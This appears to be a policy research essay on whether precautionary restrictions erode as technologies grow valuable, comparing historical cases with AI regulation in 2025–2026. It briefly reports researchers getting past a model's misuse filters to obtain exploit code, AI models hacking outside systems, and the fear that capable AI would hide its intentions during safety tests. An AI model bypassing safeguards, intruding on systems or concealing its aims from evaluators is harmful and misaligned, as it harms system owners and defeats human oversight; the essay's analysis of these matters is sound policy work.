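Demand from the AI industry has not kept reactors running everywhere. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet it shut its last reactor in May 2025. That August, 74 per cent of voters in a referendum backed restarting it, but the measure failed because they fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

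The EU's GM rules have loosened less, and for reasons unrelated to AI's electricity use. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The deal kept the old rules for crops such as MON 810 maize, which contains a gene from a bacterium.

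### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skills

Britain tried to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself with laws that formally lasted for decades. Parliament restricted foreign recruitment of skilled workers in 1718 and began to ban exports of textile machinery in 1774. It did not lift the restrictions on workers until 1824 or those on machinery until 1843.

Britain's laws against exporting textile technology were hard to enforce because the most valuable part of a machine was its design, which a worker could memorise. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America posing as a farm labourer and took no drawings with him. Within a few years he was running a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island.

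British cotton manufacturers supported the bans on exporting machinery because they wanted to keep the best machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell to those competitors. The machine makers had a stronger argument after 1824, because a skilled mechanic could then legally move to France and build a machine that his old employer could not legally ship there. By then foreign workshops were also making their own machines, so the bans lost Britain sales and gave its cotton manufacturers little protection.

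Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of British technology. That is difficult to prove. Some machines took decades to become common abroad, although a shortage of mechanics and coal may have held them back more than British law did. The bans were also meant to protect a commercial lead, not to prevent accidents, so the case is better evidence about enforcement than about how long people will tolerate a safety rule.

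### Computers and encryption

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited exports of powerful computers, which could help an enemy design nuclear weapons or break codes. American officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which extra controls applied to sales to military buyers in about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India.

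| Date of announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The speed at which computers became subject to export rules rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every eleven months on average. Almost all of the increase came after mid-1999, because ordinary computers had caught up with the old limit. Apple's new desktop computer that year, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the rules, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

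Officials had a reasonable case for raising the limit on the speed of exported computers. In 1995 Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University argued that a limit was useless if foreigners could easily reach higher speeds anyway, for instance by linking several cheap machines. But Congress's auditors complained that the government had not properly studied how the faster computers would help foreign armies. The end of the Cold War had reduced the danger, so raising the limit only partly eroded the precaution.

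The export limit on computers became stricter every year because it covered more ordinary products as technology improved, so computer makers had to ask for a higher limit. A compute threshold for AI becomes looser as training methods improve, so an AI company may only have to wait until it can train the model it wants without crossing the threshold.

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is a clearer case of erosion. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only versions with short, weak keys. Intelligence agencies and the police wanted to be able to read the messages of foreign governments and criminals. That concern remained, but in January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption products, with keys of any length, after a technical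 review.

The growth of the internet had made US export controls on encryption much more expensive. Online shops needed strong encryption to protect credit card numbers, but in 1995 a French student took about eight days to break the encryption in the exportable version of Netscape's browser. Foreign firms offered stronger encryption. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American programmers also got around the law by printing their code in books, which they could export freely, for people abroad to scan.

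The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the industry, estimated in 1998 that the encryption controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. That is $7 billion to $19 billion a year, similar to Heninger's $16 billion for cheaper nuclear electricity. Yet the encryption controls collapsed within about five years of becoming expensive, while the nuclear rules lasted for decades.

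The outcomes probably depended largely on who stood to gain from lifting the restrictions. A few rich software companies expected to lose sales because of the export controls on encryption, and civil liberties groups helped them, whereas no comparable group was waiting to build reactors. Substitutes put pressure on the export controls, because people abroad could use foreign encryption instead of American software, but took pressure off the nuclear rules, because Americans could use coal and gas instead of new reactors. Similarly, a good foreign AI model would make a national pause harder to sustain, but a good older model at home might make it easier.

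### Migration

Limits on migration are the strongest counterexample to the idea that value alone wears restrictions away. Clemens (2011), in *Economics and Emigration*, reviewed existing estimates and found that removing all barriers to migration would often raise world output by 50 to 150 per cent, compared with a few per cent at most from removing all remaining barriers to trade or capital flows.

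The gains from migration are large because the same person can earn far more in a rich country. Clemens imagines a world where one billion people earn $30,000 a year and six billion earn $5,000. He assumes that a migrant at first gains 60 per cent of the difference, or $15,000, and that the gain shrinks as more people move, averaging $7,500. If half of the poor region's people moved, they would gain about $23 trillion a year, or 38 per cent of world output.

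Migration would be worth a lot even if far fewer than three billion people moved. If the gain in Clemens's example falls steadily from $15,000 for the first migrant to nothing for the three-billionth, the first 300 million would gain about $4.3 trillion a year, or 7 per cent of world output. Many people want to migrate. In 2010 the American visa lottery had 272 applicants for every place.

Clemens stresses that the estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions. They would be too high if migrants were much less productive than local workers, or if migration badly harmed the people left behind. But he sees little reason in the evidence to think the estimates are greatly exaggerated. Even a tenth of the lowest of the common estimates would be 5 per cent of world output, far more than encryption exports were ever worth.

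Governments have nonetheless kept their limits on immigration, and one explanation is that the people who would gain most cannot vote in the countries they want to enter. A nurse in Lagos who could triple her income by moving to Ohio cannot vote there. Americans gain much less from immigration. The economist George Borjas estimated in 1995 that it raised the income of people born in the United States by only about 0.1 per cent of national output, with employers gaining and some workers losing.

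Governments have been more willing to let foreigners in where citizens can keep more of the gain. Foreigners make up more than four-fifths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they do much of the work but have few political rights. American farmers, who are well organised, have a visa programme with no cap, which grew from about 48,000 certified jobs in 2005 to about 378,000 in 2023.

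Enforcement of immigration restrictions has been far from complete. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million people were living in the United States without full legal permission in 2023. The restrictions have held in the sense that most people who want to move still cannot, even though millions have got around them.

### Housing

Limits on housing seemed an equally hard case until other economists checked the numbers. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) argued that strict building rules keep workers out of cities such as New York and San Francisco, where they would be more productive. They estimated that these limits lowered America's economic growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009, and that looser rules in three productive cities would have raised national output by 3.7 per cent, which would be about $1.1 trillion a year in today's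 economy.

In 2021, the economist Bryan Caplan found some large miscalculations in the paper, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed them, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Greaney (2026) raised a more fundamental challenge in a comment also titled *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*. When he tried to reproduce the main result, he found errors in the computer code, and looser rules appeared to lower output. He also showed that the result changed with the unit used to count people in the model, which should make no difference. After he fixed that problem, looser rules again raised output, but by about a hundredth as much as Hsieh and Moretti had reported, or roughly $11 billion a year.

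Hsieh disputes the criticism of the model. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), he replied that Greaney overlooked economy-wide effects that make the choice of unit irrelevant, but this does not answer the point about coding errors. A rough calculation suggests the true figure could lie between the two. If 5 per cent of workers moved to a more productive city and earned a fifth more there, national output would rise by about 1 per cent.

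Land prices are better evidence that building restrictions block something valuable, at least locally. Sam Bowman told 80,000 Hours that permission to build can multiply the value of farmland in south-east England by 180. He said that in about four-fifths of American cities, by contrast, at least some houses sell for little more than they cost to build. Americans who can't afford San Francisco can move to one of those cities instead, though it will often be less productive.

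Existing residents decide what their neighbours may build, and the people who would move in do not yet vote there. Bowman gives the example of Croydon, in south London, where the council let homeowners build more densely on their own plots but repealed the policy a few years later, after the opposition won control.

Restrictions on housing have started to give way in some places after half a century. In 2025 California overrode many local limits on apartment buildings near major public transport stops. Competition from other states may have played a part, since California lost a seat in Congress for the first time after the 2020 census, while Texas gained two. But this pressure took decades to build, and a safety restriction on AI that lasted as long would still be in place after most of the arguments for a temporary pause had stopped applying.

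### Would voters and foreign rivals make AI different?

People who expect AI restrictions to erode can point out that, unlike would-be migrants, AI's owners, employees and customers vote in the country that would restrict it. They also have far more money than would-be migrants. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power.

AI could come to resemble migration, because AI that could do most office work would affect the labour market much like the arrival of a huge number of skilled workers willing to accept very low pay. Voters who have kept out foreign workers to limit competition for jobs may not welcome competition from AI either, particularly if most of the profits go to investors. Office workers also have many more votes than the owners of AI companies.

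The other reply is that foreign competition could put more pressure on AI restrictions than on limits on immigration or housing. A country that admits more migrants or builds more houses may become richer, but it doesn't usually threaten countries that don't. Canada admitted many more immigrants per person than the United States for years, and American politicians felt little need to match it. Canada then cut its immigration targets in 2024, partly because housing had become expensive. A government would find it much harder to ignore a rival whose AI could win a war or take over whole export industries.

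This reply is strong if AI gives its users a large and lasting advantage. It is weaker if other countries can catch up within months or adopt similar restrictions. Accepting these replies means giving up the simplest version of the erosion argument, that economic value alone wears restrictions away. The gains from migration are enormous by almost any estimate, but they have not been enough to overcome restrictions without support from voters or a foreign threat.

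### The limits of comparing cases

People with a view about AI chose many of these examples, and they did not choose them at random. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to use a technology but did not. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it fails. Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether a government could stop a very valuable technology from spreading, and the British bans suited that question.

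There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the six features. Even if each feature had only two settings, such as strong or weak, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table below contains seven cases. Foreign competition was strong in all three cases where the restriction gave way, but enforcement was also difficult in all three, so either could be the cause.

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In 1995, encryption controls would have counted as a restriction that had held, as would American nuclear licensing in 2020. Migration limits or the EU's GM rules could give way in the 2030s.

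Most of the cases also concern the use or spread of something that already existed, whereas a pause would try to stop companies from developing something new. Slater's knowledge and encryption software could cross a border unseen, but reactors, fields and houses stay where officials can find them. The large data centres used for frontier AI are as hard to hide as reactors, though AI Impacts points out that an inspector may struggle to tell whether one is training an AI model or updating a search engine. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can move it as easily as encryption software.

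No past restriction covered a technology with as many claimed uses as AI. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that history offers little evidence about regulating anything that could raise output tenfold, because few such technologies have existed. Their closest comparisons are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody seriously tried to hold those back worldwide for safety, so neither case is evidence of whether such an attempt would have lasted.

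### The cases side by side

In the table, "opposition" means the people who wanted to keep the restriction. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Restriction | Forgone value | Who would gain from lifting it | Substitutes | Foreign competition | Opposition | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules | Up to about $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, more in health | Electricity users and people breathing polluted air | Coal and gas | Weak | Strong: campaigners and fossil-fuel companies | Easy | Held for decades, now loosening |
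| EU limits on growing GM crops | Less than €1 billion a year for farmers | Some farmers and seed companies | Ordinary seed and imported GM feed | Moderate | Strong: consumers and campaigners | Easy | Mostly held, with an exemption agreed for many gene-edited plants |
| British bans on emigrating artisans and exported machinery | Unknown | Machine makers, skilled workers and foreign buyers | Machines built abroad | Strong | Moderate: cotton manufacturers | Hard | Repealed in 1824 and 1843 |
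| US limits on computer exports | Unknown | Computer makers | Foreign machines and linked cheap ones | Strong | Moderate: security officials | Increasingly hard | Limit rose 95-fold between 1995 and 2002 |
| US limits on encryption exports | $7 billion to $19 billion a year | Software companies and internet users | Hundreds of foreign products | Strong | Strong: intelligence agencies and police | Very hard | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
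| Limits on migration to rich countries | Often put at 50 to 150 per cent of world output | Mainly migrants, who cannot vote there | Few for migrants | Weak | Strong: many voters | Partial | Held, with exceptions and many evasions |
| Limits on housing in productive US cities | Disputed: about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent of US output | Newcomers, developers and some landowners | Cheaper cities | Weak abroad, moderate between states | Strong: existing residents | Easy | Held for decades, loosening in places |

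## What happened to AI rules in 2025 and 2026 when they became costly

No government has yet imposed a long pause on frontier AI, so the rules of 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence for or against the erosion argument. But some of these rules imposed costs on companies that had the means to oppose them, so this section examines how quickly officials changed those rules and what they replaced them with.

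### The order that withdrew Anthropic's best models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix flaws in software. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including those who lived in America or worked for Anthropic, could use either version. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

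The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic replied that the danger was small. It found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

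On the day of the order, Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it supported a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the order's cost to Anthropic ahead of its planned share sale. The forecaster expected annual revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027 with or without the order, partly because Anthropic's popular coding product ran on older models that the order did not affect. The order's main harm to Anthropic was the risk of a much worse outcome.

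| Forecast | Before the order | On 18 June | After officials lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after the share sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low estimate of the same value (10 per cent chance of less) | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Late estimate of the sale date (10 per cent chance of later) | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

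The middle estimate rose because investors had valued SpaceX highly, not because of the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that even a short restriction can worry a company's owners long before it reduces sales.

Customers and allies objected too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took a useful tool away from the people who defend computer networks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos when the order ended that access.

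### Why officials lifted the order

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. FutureSearch's forecaster had expected Fable to come back around 22 July.

The best-documented explanation is that Anthropic and the government made a deal about security. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials told the company during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their concerns. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff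 and computing power for testing them.

It is less clear how much the new filter reduced the danger. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials had not explained which changes or assurances persuaded them. The filter may have mattered partly because it gave officials a respectable reason to back down.

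The government restored Mythos, the more dangerous version, first and limited it to American organisations that could use it for defence. If it had mainly wanted to protect Anthropic's sales, it would probably have started with Fable, the version for the general public. The order fits a concern about security better than one about lost revenue, though the government may still have hurried because network defenders were losing something valuable.

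Some observers suspected that the order had little to do with the model and that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). On 17 June President Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in France. Asked afterwards whether the company was a threat, Trump answered, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe" (The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). If the order was a punishment, its end reflects a personal relationship much more than the value of AI. But later that month the administration also pressed OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The security fears were therefore probably real, even if the feud made officials more willing to act on them.

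Poor preparation also played a part. A rule about foreign nationals might work for a machine that has to be shipped abroad, but it makes much less sense for a chatbot whose owner can't tell where its users were born. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed AI's risks and so had never hired the experts they now needed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes him calling the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

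Economic pressure acted on Anthropic as well as on governments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the company's share sale. The more a restriction costs a company, the more the company may concede to end it. Anthropic got its models back, but the government gained more access than it had before, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. The ban ended quickly, though this may not count as erosion, and government oversight grew.

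### Europe's delay for high-risk AI

The European Union loosened and tightened its AI Act in the same amendment, the Digital Omnibus. The Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to test their systems, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

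The expected cost of these rules was modest for a single system. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a supplier would pay €9,000 to €14,500 to meet the requirements and verify compliance for a typical €170,000 system, or 5 to 9 per cent of its price. Companies worried about larger costs if they misread the law or had to redesign a product after regulators clarified it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a delay, and in November the Commission proposed one. Parliament and national governments then took eight months to agree on the law, over objections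 from civil liberties groups.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the bodies responsible for technical standards had missed their deadline. These standards tell companies in detail how to comply. The original proposal supports this explanation, because it would have let the duties start sooner if the standards were ready. Legislators replaced that arrangement with fixed dates, which gave companies more certainty but guaranteed the delay.

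Late standards cannot fully explain the delay, because the Commission already knew about them when it refused a pause in July. By November it had begun a broader campaign to simplify European regulation, partly in response to Draghi, and the US government was pressing it to relax its digital rules. Most likely, worries about growth made the delay attractive and unfinished standards made it easy to defend. The delay did not require a change of government, since Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when the EU adopted the Act and when the Commission proposed the delay.

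The same Omnibus banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn photographs into fake nudes. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Around the start of that year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had made sexualised images of real women and children, and the public was furious.

Legislators thus postponed rules against possible harms and added a rule against one that had already occurred. The ban restricted hardly any legitimate business and did not depend on technical standards, so cost and practicality both help explain the difference. Because it responded to an existing harm, the ban was not a precautionary restriction, and it provides little evidence about whether a limit on future models would last.

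The Omnibus also left the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, on their original timetable. If the wealth of the affected companies had determined which duties were postponed, these would have been the obvious choice. But these duties are far less restrictive than a pause. They mostly require documentation, testing and reporting, and leading companies were already doing much of that work.

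### Government access before release

In the United States, President Trump revoked an order from President Biden on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The obvious explanation is the change of government, since AI had not become more valuable that day. Trump opposed AI regulation for the rest of the year, including regulation by the states.

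His administration changed course after Anthropic showed Mythos to a limited group in April 2026 and warned that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary system for testing such models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

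A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days for its review, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump had planned to sign the stricter version but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Companies therefore got the review period cut by two thirds less than two weeks after Politico published the draft.

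The length of the review mattered because a longer delay could cost billions of dollars more. Suppose new models add half a percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy. If a review delays every model's release by 30 days, the economy runs about a month behind in those gains, which costs roughly $12.5 billion a year. A 90-day review would cost roughly $37.5 billion a year. Companies can reduce these costs by preparing for launch during the review. Unlike the cost of a pause, the cost of a fixed delay also doesn't grow much over time, because users stay the same number of days behind.

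The voluntary system soon looked less voluntary. Anthropic lost its models ten days after Trump signed the order, and by the end of the month OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved customers. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary system of approval.

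Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that executives who had expected Trump to leave them alone now wanted a formal process, because they found improvised decisions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. A company can plan for a 30-day review, but not for a letter that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and takes effect immediately. Industry pressure can therefore replace a costly restriction with a cheaper, more durable one instead of ending all oversight.

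The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to release it, but The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are enforcing it strictly or letting models pass with little scrutiny.

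### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump dismissed calls for stronger regulation, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, which by then combined xAI and SpaceX. The one-page agreement called for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

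The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. By the end of that month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

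Security fears seem to be the main reason for the Accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, which included the summer's break-ins by AI models. An election was five weeks away, and most voters thought AI was moving too fast. The companies may have hoped that a promise to police themselves would keep Congress from writing a law. While asking companies to be more careful, Trump also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

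### Does this tightening contradict the erosion argument?

AI became much more valuable between January 2025 and December 2026, yet an American government that disliked regulation ended up with more control over frontier models than it had wanted. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that precautionary restrictions wear away as AI becomes more valuable.

As AI improves, a restriction can become more valuable as well as more costly, which the simple version ignores. A model that is better at finding software flaws is worth more to the companies that defend networks, but it is also more useful to the criminals who attack them. In the earlier example, a restriction had a 23 per cent chance of surviving a contest between equally effective sides. If only its cost to opponents doubles, the chance falls to 13 per cent. If its value to supporters also doubles, the chance stays at 23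 per cent. AI progress therefore weakens a restriction only if the cost to opponents grows faster than the value to supporters. In the summer of 2026, officials' fear, which adds to that value, was growing very fast.

The erosion argument holds up better if it is limited to rules that delay or withdraw products. American measures of this kind shrank quickly. The 90-day review became a 30-day one, and the withdrawal order lasted less than three weeks. The measures that have grown, such as testing and audits, are cheap by comparison for companies of this size.

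People who expect restrictions to erode should not rely too heavily on this. If they count every restriction that lasts as cheap and every one that fails as expensive, no evidence could prove them wrong. They need to say in advance what evidence would. A good example would be a mandatory review that kept an important model off the market for six months, survived a campaign by the model's developer and then applied to the next model too. No such review had happened by early December 2026.

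### Promises that companies made to themselves

Companies can weaken their own safety rules without persuading legislators, so competition should erode those rules especially quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

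With this clause, OpenAI openly admits that a safety rule could depend on what competitors do. Before adjusting its requirements, it must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and its safeguards could be weak and still be more protective than the rival's.

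Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In the new version, it dropped that general promise and said it would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

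Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results. Unclear tests make it hard to write a rule about when to stop, because people must be able to recognise when the limit has been reached. That would justify writing a better rule, but it doesn't explain why the decision to stop should depend on whether Anthropic is ahead.

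This change is the clearest example here of erosion under competitive pressure, because Anthropic still believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Military pressure is a less convincing explanation, even though the dispute with the Defense Department peaked the same week. Anthropic refused the department's demands a few days later, which a company giving up its principles to please the military would not do.

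Anthropic loosened its old promise before it had ever forced the company to halt a training run. Measuring only how long restrictions last after they become burdensome would miss cases like this. Companies can also leave a policy unchanged and ignore the people who are supposed to apply it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

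### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). He said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

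Anthropic accepted the delay and the loss of some revenue though no one ordered it to, which is evidence against the view that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. If the company had annual revenue of $93 billion, as FutureSearch forecast for May 2027, and the next model raised that by a tenth, a six-week wait would cost it about $1.1 billion.

Amodei's stated motive is believable. He had been calling for a slower pace for months, and on 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Commercial motives may also have contributed. A company that markets itself as careful benefits from being seen to wait, particularly after the summer's incidents. Anthropic had also priced its share sale on 18 November, twelve days before the announcement, so the news could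 no longer disrupt it.

The delay was also easier to accept because it slowed progress so little. Smaller experiments continued, and researchers could use their results in the larger training run when it began. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This estimate comes from a model and does not include the value of better security or of showing other companies that a delay is possible.

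Anthropic's policy change in February and its delay in November are less contradictory than they look. The promise it gave up in February could have stopped it for as long as a danger remained, whatever its rivals did, but in November it chose a short delay whose length it could control. The delay would be better tested if a rival released a much stronger model before Anthropic thought its own was ready to train, because Amodei would then have to decide whether to keep six weeks as the minimum.

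## How the design of a restriction affects whether it lasts

Anthropic can end its own delay whenever it likes, but a legislature has to decide in advance how a restriction will end. That decision can matter more for whether the restriction lasts than how much it costs anyone.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president are each as likely to support a pause on frontier AI as to oppose it. If the pause continues until Congress repeals it, its opponents need all three to agree, so the pause has a seven-in-eight chance of surviving. If it expires after two years unless Congress renews it, its supporters need all three, so the chance falls to one in eight, even though the economic pressure is the same. The gap would be smaller if one party controlled all three, because a side that won one of them would probably win the others too.

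### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. From the early 1980s, Congress used its yearly spending laws to ban new oil leases off large parts of the American coast, so the ban would lapse each autumn unless Congress passed it again. Congress renewed it every year until 2008, when fuel prices passed $4 a gallon. The ban lasted a quarter of a century despite the yearly deadline, but opponents had to block renewal only once to end it.

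Congress also put ten-year limits on two gun laws. It let a 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, but it has repeatedly renewed a 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find. Few people made or wanted undetectable guns, so few had a reason to fight renewal. A sunset clause is therefore most likely to end a restriction that causes somebody large losses, as a pause on frontier AI would.

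A review date is milder than an expiry date. Officials must reconsider the rule and publish their reasons by a certain day, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. This makes the rule less likely to lapse by accident, but it also does less to stop the rule from outlasting its justification, since officials can publish the same reasons every time.

### Who has to prove safety

Matthew Barnett thought a temporary pause could turn into a long one even if nobody set out to extend it. One of his two reasons was that companies might have to prove new models safe before the pause could end. He doubted they could do this within six months, or perhaps even within decades. Many safety researchers fear that a capable AI would hide its intentions during testing, so good behaviour in a test would prove little.

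Passing tests could be weak evidence of safety even if AI systems hid nothing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system doesn't change between tests, one with a 20 per cent risk would pass three in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk would do so 73 per cent of the time. Regulators could hardly tell the two apart. But a system with an 80 per cent risk would pass all three less than 1 per cent of the time, so the tests would still catch the most dangerous systems.

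With tests like these, whether a system is released depends largely on the burden of proof. A law that allowed any system to be released unless it failed one of three tests would, half the time, let through the system with a 20 per cent risk. A stricter law might require 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent. A system would then need about 300 passes in a row, and even one with a risk of 0.1 per cent would fail at least once about a quarter of the time. The stricter law could keep safe systems off the market for years.

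In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but the Food and Drug Administration generally has to show that a dietary supplement is dangerous before removing it from the market. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a weight-loss aid associated with heart attacks and strokes, in 1997 but did not ban supplements containing it until 2004.

### Stored-up computing power

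Barnett's other reason was that chips would pile up during a pause. When it ended, companies could use them all at once, and AI might become much more capable almost overnight. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump. Officials would expect this, so they might keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that procrastination could have the same effect. He compares officials to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. They might sincerely plan to lift the pause next year, then delay again when next year came. Few of them would be very old or very ill, so most would have time to wait for whatever cures AI might bring.

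A cautious government sees stored-up chips as a reason to fear a dangerous jump in AI capability, while one that distrusts its rival sees an advantage the rival might take first. In Gan's model, growing computing power shortens the time to respond to cheating. Other pressures also grow, because forgone output accumulates and a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the most capable models each year.

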